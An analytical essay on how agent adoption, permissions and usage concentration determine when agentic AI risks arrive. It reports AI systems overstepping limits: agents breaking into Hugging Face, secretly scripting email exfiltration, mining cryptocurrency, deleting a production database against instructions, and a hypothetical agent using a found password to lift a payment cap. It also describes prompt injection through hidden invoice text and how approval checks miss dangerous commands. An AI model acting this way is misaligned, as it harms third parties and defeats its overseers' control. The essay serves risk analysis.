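# What observed AI agent adoption implies for when agentic risks arrive

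## Agents, permissions and what it means for a risk to arrive

AI agents are language models with tools that let them take actions such as running code, editing files, sending messages or moving money, whereas a chatbot only produces text. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 widely used agents, 24 of which were released or gained major agentic features in 2024 and 2025. By November 2026, every major US bank was using agents somewhere in its business. Agents being tested at OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, had by then broken into another company's systems.

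Forecasts of when agents will do serious harm often start from what the models can do. The timing also depends on who runs the agents, what access they give them, how closely they watch them and on what scale they use them.

### What an agent can do alone

Suppose the bookkeeper of a small building firm tells an agent to pay the invoices due this week. The agent searches the firm's mailbox, opens the invoices, looks up each supplier in the accounting program, enters the payments at the bank and emails the suppliers that the money is on its way. Each step is a tool call, meaning one use of one tool. The searches only read information. The payments and emails use action tools, which change something outside the model. They are also irreversible, meaning that nobody can undo them with reasonable effort or expense.

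Researchers disagree about how much a system must do to count as an agent. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic's study of how people use its Claude models, counts any AI system with tools that let it take actions. Anthropic chose this broad definition because it often cannot see how a customer has built an agent, but it can see and classify single tool calls. Staufer and colleagues use a narrower definition, which requires an agent to work with little human input, break a broad goal into steps (in practice, make at least three tool calls in a row unaided), have write access to a computer and cope with unfamiliar tasks. The bookkeeper's agent meets both definitions. An assistant that only sorts incoming mail into folders meets the first but probably not the second, so a count of agents is hard to interpret without knowing which definition it uses.

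How much the agent can do without the bookkeeper depends on its permissions and its approval settings. Permissions determine what it can technically read, change or spend, such as whether it has a login for the bank or only for the mailbox, and whether the bank caps its payments at, say, €5,000. Approval settings determine when it must stop and ask her. Coding agents have the same two layers. For its agent Codex, OpenAI distinguishes the sandbox, a walled-off part of the computer that limits where Codex can write and whether it can reach the network, from the approval policy, which determines when Codex must ask first, such as before leaving the sandbox. OpenAI has also published an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 agent actions inside the company. The sandbox was the main restraint on the 9,280 actions (about 93 per cent) that stayed inside it. The other 720 went to a reviewer, which approved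 713 and denied 7.

The reviewer in that snapshot was software, which is becoming normal. Anthropic's *Permission modes*, the manual page for its coding agent Claude Code, describes several levels of oversight. In Manual mode the agent asks before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. A looser mode lets it change files in the working folder without asking. In auto mode a second model checks actions in the user's place, and a bypass mode skips nearly all checks. In February 2026 new users still started in Manual mode. Anthropic made auto mode the default on most of its paid plans in August, and later versions extended this to all plans. A setting is a form of auto-approve if it lets an agent act without asking a person before each step, even if a machine checks the actions. An action is unattended if no person approves it beforehand or watches it happen.

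A person who approves an agent's actions may not be watching closely. Users approve 97 per cent of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), though most of those prompts presumably concern harmless commands. The software practitioners interviewed and surveyed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) watched their agents more or less closely depending on how risky the task felt, how far they trusted the agent and how tired or rushed they were. They also cared whether an action matched what they had wanted and whether they could reverse it. The study recommends that permission systems keep what an agent may do separate from what the user asked for. For example, if a bookkeeper asks her agent to pay this week's invoices and it has permission to pay anyone up to €5,000, it could make a payment she never asked for without exceeding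 its permissions.

### Misuse, accident and loss of oversight

A chatbot usually causes harm through a person who acts on its output. An agent can cause harm directly, as Staufer and colleagues point out, and it can do so in three ways. The building firm example illustrates all three.

Misuse means a person uses an agent to cause harm. A fraudster sends the firm an invoice with a line of white text on a white background, which instructs any agent that reads it to pay a different account, and the agent pays. Security researchers call this prompt injection. The fraudster could also use his own agents to write forged invoices to thousands of firms.

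An accident is harm that nobody intended. For example, a supplier sends a reminder for an invoice the firm has already paid, and the agent pays it again. The programmer Simon Willison treats accidents and prompt injection as separate safety problems, and he worries more about prompt injection.

Loss of oversight means agents act outside what their operators authorised, without the operators knowing or being able to stop them in time. One invoice comes to €7,000, and the bank refuses the payment because it is over the cap. The agent finds the owner's banking password in an old email, raises the cap and pays. The bookkeeper learns of it from the statement at the end of the month. Unlike the double payment, which was a mistake in work the agent was authorised to do, this payment relied on a password nobody had given it.

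Other authors categorize the risks differently, and the choice affects when a risk counts as having arrived. *How are AI agents used?* (2026), a study of 177,000 agent tools, puts mistakes and misalignment in one group and misuse in another. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, uses "loss of control" for AI systems that operate outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it. The experts judged, from evidence published before December 2025, that current systems lacked the capabilities for this. The stolen password would not meet their definition because its owner can change it.

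A UN scientific panel set a lower threshold in September 2026. According to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*, the panel described loss of control as a situation in which humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. Two months earlier, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts open-source models and datasets. They compromised its production systems between 11 and 13 July, and OpenAI did not detect suspicious activity on its own side until 19 July. This was a clear case of loss of oversight, but the intrusion ended after about two and a half days, so it falls short of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* definition.

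### What counts as arrival

The arrival of a risk can mean the first confirmed case, cases that keep recurring, or harm large enough to matter to a whole country. These can be years apart.

The first case of a risk can go unconfirmed for months. In *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, Forlini (2026) reported in October 2026 that OpenAI had rated two newly disclosed incidents "critical" and had not discovered or disclosed them until months after they happened. The date of the first case also depends on what counts as a case. In December 2025 researchers working with Alibaba's ROME model noticed that its agents were attempting to mine cryptocurrency and open hidden network connections. In November 2026 OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, but had never run them. The first loss of oversight dates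 to December 2025 at the latest if attempts count, but later if a case requires damage to an outside party, as in the Hugging Face break-in.

A risk recurs when cases come often enough for an operator or an insurer to plan for them. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British organisation that tracks reported loss-of-control incidents, counted 11.3 a day in the 30 days to 7 August 2026, compared with an earlier peak of 10.5 in March. By that measure the risk already recurs. But the count depends on reports, so it can rise when journalists and users pay more attention, and it does not show whether incidents are growing faster than use.

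National harm is harm on the scale of a stopped payment system or unreachable emergency lines. *How are AI agents used?* gives both as examples: agents that all withdraw money at once could start a bank run, and agents with a phone tool could flood lines built for human callers. It calls such structural risks mostly theoretical as of March 2026. Eight months later, a Reuters report in Business Standard, *US banks tighten AI-agent controls after models bypass safety safeguards* (2026), still found no bank affected by this kind of incident. Several large and mid-sized banks had begun, though, to limit how long agents may keep working and to block their access to passwords.

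Anyone deciding when to act has to choose one of these senses. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act early may lock in measures that do not work, while those that wait for conclusive data may leave people unprotected. A first loss of oversight has already been confirmed, but national harm has not occurred. If the recent delays in discovery are typical, a ministry that waits for national harm could let the early stages pass without anyone outside the company knowing.

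### Exposure, incident rate and severity

Exposure is the amount of agent activity in which something could go wrong, counted in tool calls, sessions or agent-hours. (Risk researchers also use the word for how far an organisation interacts with or depends on AI, as in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts.) The incident rate is the number of incidents divided by exposure. It follows that

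expected incidents = exposure × incident rate

and, since a double payment and a halted payment system are hardly comparable, one multiplies the expected incidents of each kind by their average severity and adds up the results. This fits the definition of risk in the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), the combination of a harm's probability and its severity.

An invented example shows how losses depend on error rates, use and permissions together. Ten thousand firms each let agents make 200 payments a month, or 2 million in total. If one payment in 100,000 is a duplicate, and each duplicate costs €3,000, the firms lose €60,000 a month on 20 duplicates. If a better model halves the error rate while use grows fourfold, duplicates rise to 40 a month and the loss to €120,000. If every firm then caps its agent's payments at €1,000 each, the same 40 mistakes cost at most €40,000, without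 any change to the model. A firm can also remove the exposure by not giving the task to an agent. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written jointly with agencies in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain, advises organisations to consider other solutions for repetitive tasks, including dropping low-value processes, before they hand them to an agent.

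Exposure to risks such as mistaken payments and misdirected emails is better measured by agents' irreversible tool calls than by all their calls. Anthropic classified 998,481 tool calls by its customers' agents and found that about 0.8 per cent, or roughly 8,000, appeared irreversible. This figure is approximate because a Claude model did the classifying and because jobs with long chains of calls weigh more heavily in the sample.

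The incident rate depends on the model, the settings and the people using them. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers do coding work with an agent and, partway through, replaced one permission prompt with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. The testers stopped it 13.6 per cent of the time, while auto mode, which reviews commands automatically, blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. Tiredness or habit also mattered, since testers caught about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic ran the experiment to justify its new default. The testers also had none of their own code at stake, so they were probably less careful than people at work would be. The gap between the testers and auto mode is still large, and it came from the approval setting alone. Willison accepts that automatic review is better than constant clicking, but adds that 11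 per cent of the dangerous commands still got through.

The formula is weakest where incidents are not independent. Nearly all the agents in *The 2025 AI Agent Index* run on three families of models (GPT, Claude and Gemini), and *How are AI agents used?* points out that an alignment failure in a widely deployed model spreads to every agent built on it. A year's worth of expected duplicate payments might then happen in a single afternoon. The expected number would be the same, but national harm would be much more likely. Misuse also makes the formula less reliable, because fraudsters look for the firms with the loosest settings, and the rate rises when they find them.

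Developers use capability tests to decide whether a model needs more safeguards before release. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) observes that these tests concern what a model can do and do not directly measure the risk it poses. They do not account for how many people will run the model, which logins they will give it or whether anyone will monitor it. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) accordingly separates capability, how well an agent performs on tests, from autonomy, how much it does without its user's involvement.

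The autonomy an agent is capable of can differ greatly from the autonomy it has in practice. METR, which measures the length of tasks AI models can complete, estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% chance of completing tasks that take a person nearly five hours. In Anthropic's data on Claude Code from around the start of 2026, the agent worked for a median of about 45 seconds before stopping, and only one stretch in a thousand lasted longer than roughly 42 minutes. The figures measure different things, since METR's is human working time and Anthropic's is elapsed time, but Anthropic takes them as signs of a "deployment overhang", meaning that models could handle more autonomy than users give them.

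If that is right, exposure and severity can jump without any new model, because users or developers loosen the settings. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) adds that a deployment may gain tools or duties after its evaluation, which leaves the earlier findings incomplete. Capability tests still have the advantage that developers can run them before release, while data on use come only afterwards. But a test that gives an agent working tools also creates exposure, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face did so during such a test.

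One view is that serious incidents will follow the spread of agents through ordinary firms, where most routine payments, records and customers are. Another is that they will come earlier, from the heaviest users, the small share of people and organisations that run the most agents for the longest with the least supervision. A third is that they will come first from AI developers' own agents, because developers use unreleased models internally before anyone outside can.

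## The view that risks arrive as ordinary firms adopt agents

If agents do most of their harm where ordinary firms use them, the timing of that harm depends on how quickly firms adopt them. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Kapoor and Narayanan, is the best-known case for slow adoption. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, and expect it to transform the economy over decades even if models keep improving fast.

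### Why they expect slow adoption

Kapoor and Narayanan separate four stages that people often lump together as AI progress. Invention develops new methods, such as large language models, and innovation turns those methods into products. Adoption is a person's or firm's decision to use a product. Diffusion is the wider spread of its use, which sometimes happens only after firms reorganise or legislators change the law. Narayanan's slides, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, give each stage its own measure and obstacles, and split diffusion into early adoption and a longer period of adaptation.

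| Stage | Example | How to measure it | What slows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| New methods | Large language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowd around the same ideas |
| Products | An AI code editor | Studies of how much the product helps its users | Getting a capable model to work reliably in real use |
| Early adoption | People building simple apps with AI | Surveys | Learning curves, safety concerns |
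| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation | Economic indicators | Reorganising firms, changing laws and norms |

Kapoor and Narayanan expect adoption to be slowest where errors have serious consequences. In earlier work they had listed about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting who will commit a crime or which child is at risk of abuse. Most still used simple statistical techniques that were decades old. Complex models are hard to test for every situation they will meet. Kapoor and Narayanan give the example of a sepsis warning tool from Epic, a health-records company, which looked accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. Its training data included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so the tool had partly learned to predict cases that doctors had already recognized.

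Kapoor and Narayanan also compare self-driving cars with AlphaZero, which learned in a few hours to play chess better than any human, because losing a practice game does no harm. Self-driving cars improved through a similar cycle of practice, but it took over two decades because each round had to be safe enough for real roads. They use the term "capability-reliability gap" for the difference between what a system can do and what it does dependably, and they consider this gap a major reason why useful agents have been hard to build.

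Even where mistakes do little harm, organisations change slowly. Factories gained little from electric power for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central generating station, until owners redesigned their buildings around production lines. Kapoor and Narayanan expect something similar with AI, and they think slow adoption will also slow the technology itself, because models will increasingly have to learn from real use. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* summarises their view as saying that each advance in AI has to wait until firms have widely deployed the last one. It also mentions that AI might avoid this delay if becoming superhuman at coding gave it general skills that carry over to other work without much feedback.

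*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) ties risk to adoption: "Benefits and risks are realized when AI is deployed, not when it is developed." Firms, professionals and regulators make many decisions between the development of a model and any harm it causes, and each decision is a chance to limit what the system does. The guide also disputes claims of record-breaking adoption, arguing that putting a feature in front of hundreds of millions of people is deployment, while diffusion depends on how many people use it, for how long and for what. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, fewer than 1 per cent of its users turned to them on any given day. A majority of doctors told the American Medical Association that they use AI, but that includes transcribing dictated notes. About 12 per cent asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up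 from 11 per cent the year before.

Kapoor and Narayanan concede in a note that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI systems become able to improve themselves.

### Reliability measured apart from accuracy

If unreliability holds firms back, it matters how fast agents are becoming reliable. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues (2026) borrowed from aviation and nuclear engineering to split reliability into four parts, measured by twelve metrics: consistency (the agent does the same thing when run again), robustness (it copes with small changes and faults), predictability (it can tell when it is likely to fail) and safety (its failures break few rules and do limited damage).

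The metric for consistent outcomes shows why accuracy is not enough. The researchers run each task several times, take the share of runs that succeed, *p*, and compute

consistency = average over all tasks of (2*p* − 1)²

Suppose two agents each process 60 per cent of invoices correctly. The first always succeeds on the same six invoices out of ten and always fails on the other four, so *p* is 1 or 0 for every invoice and its consistency is 1. The second gets each invoice right on three runs out of five, so *p* is 0.6 throughout and its consistency is 0.04. A bookkeeper can learn which invoices not to give the first agent, but she has to check all of the second agent's work.

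Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used two benchmarks, one with 165 general research tasks and one with 26 customer-service tasks for an airline, and ran every task five times. They also reworded the instructions, changed data formats and made tools fail with a probability of one in five. Over 24 months of releases, overall reliability improved only a little, with a moderate rise on the airline tasks and almost none on the research tasks. Most models handled broken tools well, but many had trouble when the instructions were reworded. Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones or more so, so a firm that upgrades to a more capable model may not get a more predictable one.

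The researchers left safety out of the overall score because an average would hide an agent that behaves well 99 per cent of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1 per cent. But safety is the part closest to harm, and on the airline tasks the newest models broke rules markedly less often than older ones. Their most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount. The study therefore gives firms good reason to adopt agents slowly, although harmful errors seem to be getting rarer. Both findings come from two benchmarks with one software setup each, and a language model judged the violations. The researchers also excluded deliberate attacks, so the results don't show how often prompt injection would succeed.

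They recommend requiring more reliability from agents with more autonomy. An agent that succeeds on 90 per cent of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful as an assistant, where a person checks its work, but unacceptable when it works alone. This would explain why programmers took up coding assistants so quickly.

Unreliability slows adoption only if firms notice it and act on it. Rabanser and colleagues cite failures by two agents that people were already using. Replit's coding assistant deleted a production database despite instructions forbidding it, and OpenAI's Operator made a purchase without its user's confirmation. Slow progress on reliability may therefore keep cautious firms out, which lowers exposure, while firms that adopt agents anyway have more incidents per task.

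### What the adoption surveys count

The US Census Bureau's business survey found that about 18 per cent of firms used AI in November 2025 and 22 per cent in July 2026. The figures cover AI of any kind, so a florist who uses a chatbot to write her newsletter counts the same as an insurer whose agents settle claims. They also mostly reflect small firms, because most American firms are small.

The consultancy McKinsey asked about agents specifically, and *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, reported that 40 per cent of firms with revenue above $1 billion were scaling them. This is compatible with the Census figure because McKinsey's covers only large companies. Together the figures suggest that the largest firms are adopting agents first. This matters for risk because the 22 per cent of firms that use AI could then handle far more than 22 per cent of the country's payments and customer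 records.

Neither survey measures exposure, which also depends on how much work each firm gives to agents. Between November and July the Census figure rose four points, or a little over a fifth. If the average adopter had also doubled the work it gave to agents over that period, exposure would have grown to nearly two and a half times its November level, but the survey would have shown the same rise.

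Kapoor and Narayanan try to measure actual use more closely by counting time. They cite a study that found 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of work hours. This correction is sensible for chatbots but works less well for agents, because an agent that runs overnight takes up nobody's working hours, and oversight is weakest when work is unattended. *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) also argues that a survey of adults leaves out businesses' use through direct connections to the models, and probably misses the heaviest individual users.

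### What firms' agents look like

The engineers who build agents provide the most direct evidence that ordinary deployments are cautious. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 teams and surveyed 306 practitioners between April and November 2025, then focused on the 86 surveyed systems that were in production or pilot use. Of these agents, 68 per cent took at most ten steps before a person intervened, 92.5 per cent served human users rather than other software, and about half served the company's own employees. Teams told the interviewers that they deploy internally first because mistakes there do less harm and colleagues are around to catch them. Agents that served outside customers typically assisted an expert who checked the output.

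The teams deliberately limited what their agents could do because reliability was their biggest development problem. Some kept old models running alongside new ones because their prompts and tests depended on the old model's behavior, and upgrading would have broken the agent. Kapoor and Narayanan describe this kind of delay, in which a better model comes out but the firm's agent stays the same.

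But a limit on steps does not limit damage to the same degree. The bookkeeper's agent needs only about five tool calls to pay an invoice, so it could pay the wrong account in well under ten steps. Short runs mainly protect against mistakes that build up over a long task and against agents accessing systems they were not meant to use.

The sample also leans towards certain kinds of firms, because Pan and colleagues started from their professional contacts, recruited survey respondents partly through events at Berkeley, and found most of their interview teams in the Americas. They present the results as evidence of how practitioners approach the work and warn against reading them as fixed estimates of how common each practice is. They relied on what engineers told them and did not audit the systems. Teams with badly supervised agents had little reason to agree to an interview, so supervision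 is probably somewhat weaker than the study suggests. The data end in November 2025, before Anthropic made automatic review of its coding agent's actions the default.

### From slow firms to slow risk

The argument works best for accidents inside regulated firms. A hospital's agent can corrupt patient records only if the hospital has installed it and allowed it to edit them, so a hospital that adopts agents slowly has little exposure. Doctors also face malpractice claims, professional codes and medical device rules, all of which Kapoor and Narayanan name as safeguards. These safeguards do not always work. For example, Epic's sepsis tool reached hospitals despite them.

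All the major US banks already use agents, which counts somewhat against the claim that adoption is slowest where errors do serious harm. The new limits that several banks have placed on their agents are more consistent with it.

The argument is weaker for harms that need only a few deployers. Kapoor and Narayanan expect regulators to restrict dangerous new uses as they appear, and cite the Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden plunge in share prices in which automated high-frequency trading probably played a part. The crash led to new curbs such as circuit breakers, which pause trading when prices move too sharply. But it happened when only a specialised group of firms used high-frequency trading, and the new curbs came after the damage.

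Something similar could happen with agents well before most firms use them. Most agents are built on the same few models, so one fault could reach every adopter at once, and the early adopters include the largest companies. The number of firms using agents would then be a poor guide to when a national accident becomes possible.

The risk of misuse depends only partly on whether firms adopt agents. Slow adoption protects a firm from prompt injection, because only an agent would follow instructions hidden in an invoice. It does not protect the firm from a fraudster who uses agents to forge invoices, or from an AI developer losing oversight of its agents. Hugging Face could not have prevented the break-in by OpenAI's agents by delaying its own adoption of agents.

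Kapoor and Narayanan agree that attackers can use new AI capabilities without waiting for firms to adopt them. The journalist Derek Thompson had endorsed their argument about jobs but not their calm about risk. He cited cyberattacks, biological threats and abilities that surprise even the developers, and suggested that governments might have to stop companies from selling some products. In a Knight First Amendment Institute essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), they replied that slow diffusion is their argument about the labour market. Their argument about misuse depends on whether a new capability helps attackers or defenders more, and on how well society can withstand and recover from attacks. An attacker, they write, "does not need to go through the slow process of organizational adoption". Citing their work to show that misuse will arrive slowly therefore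 misstates their argument.

Kapoor and Narayanan are optimistic about defenders for a different reason. Automated tools that anyone can download have found software flaws at a superhuman scale for years, yet defenders gained a great deal from them because they know their own systems better than attackers do. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that earlier transitions were rough, and that for a while 15-year-olds could take down the largest online shops.

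*AI is Not Normal Technology* objects more broadly that slow adoption reflects institutions and tells us little about the technology itself. The critic grants that Kapoor and Narayanan are probably closer to right than wrong about the labour market of 2035, but argues that a change can be gradual and still be unlike anything before it. Kapoor and Narayanan have a similar view of the role of institutions. They locate many of the limits on AI outside the systems, in laws, professions and organisations, and think the limits belong there. The two sides still disagree about whether those limits bind everyone who can run a capable agent, since a hospital's compliance office, for example, has no power over a criminal or an AI developer.

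Slow adoption can even make misuse worse. Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that publicly available models trail the most capable ones by a few months at most. They list schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies as poorly defended. These organisations take much longer to change their systems, so new defensive tools will tend to reach them late. Kapoor and Narayanan want governments to fund security testing for them and to reward people who report flaws, and they call the US government's record on this so far underwhelming.

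## The view that the heaviest users set the timing

People who think the heaviest users set the timing of agentic risks focus less on how many firms have adopted agents than on how much agents do unsupervised. Unsupervised actions are the most likely to cause harm because nobody is there to stop a bad step or notice the damage while it is still small. If a small share of users generate most of these actions, serious incidents can begin while most firms have barely started using agents.

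Someone can hold this view and still agree with most of what Kapoor and Narayanan argue. Hospitals may well take decades to reorganise around AI, but a few thousand people with powerful agents and loose settings can create risks before then.

### How one user in a hundred can produce most of the risk

Suppose, to take invented numbers, that a million people use agents. Of these, 990,000 have an agent that takes 20 actions a day, and they approve every one. The other 10,000 run agents that take 2,000 unattended actions a day each. The majority then account for 19.8 million actions a day and the minority for 20 million, so 1 per cent of users produce half of all actions. If an unattended action is ten times as likely to cause harm as an approved one, and the harm is equally severe, the minority's actions carry as much expected harm as 200 million approved ones. Their share of all expected harm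 is

200 / (200 + 19.8) = 91 per cent

In this example, the number of users is a poor guide to risk. Another 100,000 ordinary users would raise expected harm by just under 1 per cent, but expected harm would nearly double if 10,000 of the existing ordinary users started using agents as heavily as the heaviest users do.

The factor of ten is an assumption, and the conclusion depends heavily on it. Anthropic's experiment with a planted dangerous command allows a rough check. The paid testers let through about 86 per cent of those commands, so removing an approval step of that quality without replacing it would make an action only about 1.16 times as dangerous. Auto mode let through 11 per cent, so an unattended action under automatic review would be about one eighth as dangerous as one reviewed by the testers.

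| Danger of an unattended action relative to an approved one | Heavy users' share of expected harm |
|---|---|
| One eighth (automatic review, as in Anthropic's experiment) | 11% |
| 1.16 times (no review, going by the same experiment) | 54% |
| 10 times (the assumption above) | 91% |

The experiment covers only the moment of approval. A person who follows an agent's work can also stop a run that has drifted from the task, or spot the first wrong payment before the agent makes forty more, so the true factor for unchecked agents is probably well above 1.16, though nobody has measured it. The table shows that "heavy user" is too broad a category. A programmer who runs ten agents in auto mode may add less risk than a colleague who runs two with all checks switched off.

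### What the Codex study found

*The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) provides detailed evidence on how unevenly people use agents. It compares use of OpenAI's agent Codex up to 11 June 2026 across three groups: individuals on free or paid personal plans, people whose employers have business or enterprise plans, and OpenAI's own staff, who have no usage limits. Software classified the requests, so the researchers did not read users' messages. They measured work mainly in output tokens, the small units of text that a model generates.

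| | Individuals | Users in organisations | OpenAI staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active users who used Codex in the past 28 days | Under 1% | 17.3% | Nearly all |
| Codex's share of output tokens from Codex and ChatGPT | 16.5% | 63.3% | 99.8% |
| Codex users who ran agents in parallel during one week | 36.1% | 32.6% | 89.3% |
| Codex users who used a skill (reusable instructions for a task) during one week | 25.7% | 30.4% | 96.2% |

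Fewer than 1% of individuals used Codex, but it generated about a sixth of all the output that individuals received. The average individual Codex user therefore got at least 20 times as much output from Codex as the average individual got from ChatGPT. In organisations the ratio was about ten.

The same pattern holds within a single profession. The average engineer in an organisation generated 26.8 per cent of their tokens with Codex, but Codex produced 88.3 per cent of all engineers' tokens combined, because the engineers who use it most generate far more tokens than the rest. Among legal staff the figures were 1.9 and 17.6 per cent.

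Token counts are only a rough measure of actions. An agent that writes a long program generates many tokens but may take few actions, and it can delete a database with one short command. The products also overlap, since some Codex use is only conversation and some ChatGPT use is agent work. In the week before 11 June, 60.3 per cent of Codex turns and 21.9 per cent of ChatGPT turns used at least one outside tool, where a turn is one request and the agent's work on it.

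Running times give a better indication of how closely agents are supervised. On 11 June the median OpenAI employee had Codex working for 2.5 hours. Employees at the 99th percentile ran agents for about 71 hours in an average day, equivalent to three agents working around the clock. Someone who watched one of those agents for ten hours a day would see about a seventh of the work. These figures include pauses of up to 30 minutes, which inflates them somewhat, but exclude batch jobs, which probably get the least attention.

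At some point in the week, 28.6 per cent of Codex users at OpenAI also had five or more agents running at once. Outside the company, about two thirds of users never ran two at once, and most of the rest never ran more than two. Running times were also much lower outside OpenAI, although the gap between the top 1 per cent and other users was widening there too. Over the period studied, daily running time at the 99th percentile rose by about 25 per cent among users in organisations and about 50 per cent among individuals.

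Users were also handing over larger pieces of work. In December 2025, 35.4 per cent of individual Codex users made at least one request that would have taken an experienced person an hour or more. By May 2026, 70.2 per cent did. For requests that would have taken eight hours or more, the share rose from 2.1 to 25.6 per cent. People tended to hand over the biggest piece first, then ask for refinements, since the first request in a thread was more than twice as likely as the fourth to involve over an hour of human work.

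These task lengths are the least certain numbers in the study. A model estimated them from the requests of 0.1 per cent of individual users, all of whom had agreed to let OpenAI train on their data. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) calls the thresholds "directional rather than exact". The measure also rises when people make more requests, because one long request in a month is enough to count.

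Johnston and colleagues treat OpenAI's staff as a preview of other workplaces. They report that agent use inside OpenAI in the second half of 2025 looked much like use in outside organisations in mid-2026, with engineers ahead of other staff. Other staff then caught up, and in legal and recruiting, Codex's share of output rose from about 20 per cent in early April 2026 to about 75 per cent within a month, during a company-wide push that included training sessions.

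Kapoor and Narayanan use the slow electrification of factories to predict slow change. Johnston and colleagues use the same history to suggest that agents may spread faster, because an office can try new ways of working with software without rebuilding its floor or replacing its machines. But the difficulty of experimenting explains only part of the delay. A law firm also has to satisfy its clients, its insurer and its regulator, while OpenAI's lawyers work for a company that wants them to use Codex. The jump from 20 to 75 per cent is therefore better evidence of what a willing organisation can do than of how a typical one will behave.

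All six authors list OpenAI as an affiliation, two of them as paid contractors who also hold university posts. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI says 98% of its employees now use Codex agents*, points out that every metric comes from OpenAI, which sells the product. Counts of users and tokens come from the company's logs and involve less judgement than the task lengths, but no outsider has checked them. For people who also use another company's agents, the data cover only part of their agent use.

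The study's larger gap for questions of risk is that it does not cover incidents, permissions or approval settings. It shows that a few people generate a large share of agent activity. The running times suggest that much of this activity goes unwatched, but that inference is strong only for the top few per cent.

### Concentration among firms and elsewhere

OpenAI's *Enterprise signals* also compares the company's business customers. It defines "frontier firms" as the 10 per cent of customers with the most output tokens per active user in a given month, and "typical firms" as the 10 per cent in the middle. In January 2026 frontier firms generated 2.6 times as many tokens per user as typical ones. By June the ratio was 8.3, ranging from 5.3 in manufacturing to 11.7 in information and technology.

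OpenAI redraws the groups each month, so the leading firms in June may not be the ones that led in January, and a ranking by usage will always produce some gap. Even so, the tripling of the gap means that average use per customer could rise steeply in the first half of 2026 while a typical firm's use grew only modestly.

Activity is similarly concentrated in very different settings. *What Do AI Agents Talk About?* (2026) found that the top 1 per cent of 47,379 agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, produced 76 per cent of all posts and comments. Most of that was harmless chatter, so the figure measures activity, not danger. Even among OpenAI's researchers, all heavy users by outside standards, the top tenth used about $23,000 of agent work a day at list prices in October, compared with a median of about $2,400, according to the Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно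 выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

### How growth shortens the wait

Fast growth in use limits how long safer agents can delay agentic risks. Johnston and colleagues found that the number of weekly active Codex users grew more than fivefold between 1 January and 1 June 2026. Fivefold growth is about 2.3 doublings (log₂ 5), so the number doubled about every 2.2 months.

Suppose that exposure grows in step with users. Let *E* be the number of actions a month at the start, *D* the doubling time in months and *r* the chance that any one action causes a serious incident. The expected number of incidents by month *t* is then

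*r* × *E* × (*D* / ln 2) × (2^(*t*/*D*) − 1)

The first expected incident falls in the month when this reaches 1. If that month is some way off, the "− 1" hardly matters, so making agents ten times safer (dividing *r* by ten) means 2^(*t*/*D*) has to grow ten times larger to compensate. That takes log₂ 10, or about 3.3, more doublings. At 2.2 months each, the delay is about seven months.

An invented example shows how growth in use changes the timing. If agents take a constant 100 million actions a month and one action in 10 billion causes a serious incident, the first incident is expected after 100 months. Agents that are ten times safer delay it to 1,000 months, or 83 years. If use starts at the same level but doubles every 2.2 months, the first incident is expected after about 11 months, or about 18 with the safer agents.

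The date is an average and could easily be wrong in a single case. If incidents are independent, the chance that at least one has happened by then is about 63 per cent. The calculation also treats every user as equally risky, which contradicts the concentration argument. It needs the growth rate of unattended actions, which could be higher or lower than the growth rate of users.

It may be lower, because many of the new users are beginners who hand over small jobs. OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* reports that knowledge workers made up about a fifth of Codex users in June and that their numbers were growing more than three times as fast as developers'. If most newcomers approve each step, the number of users grows faster than the number of unattended actions, and the wait is longer than seven months per tenfold improvement.

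The heaviest users are also increasing their use. At the 99th percentile of OpenAI's staff, daily agent running time grew by nearly 88 per cent between 7 April and mid-June, an increase that required no new users. When the number of heavy users and the work each one delegates both grow, exposure doubles in less time than either does alone, so a safety improvement delays the risks for less time.

Other user counts suggest growth at least as fast as the study's. Kahn's *OpenAI sees Codex users spike to 1.6 million* (2026) gave that figure at the start of March, and OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026) reported more than 5 million weekly users on 2 June. If both figures count weekly users, the doubling time was a little under two months. By late July OpenAI claimed 10 million users, according to NDTV's *OpenAI's Agents Reach 10 Million Users After ChatGPT Work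 Debut*, but that total included a newly released product, so it is not comparable with the earlier counts.

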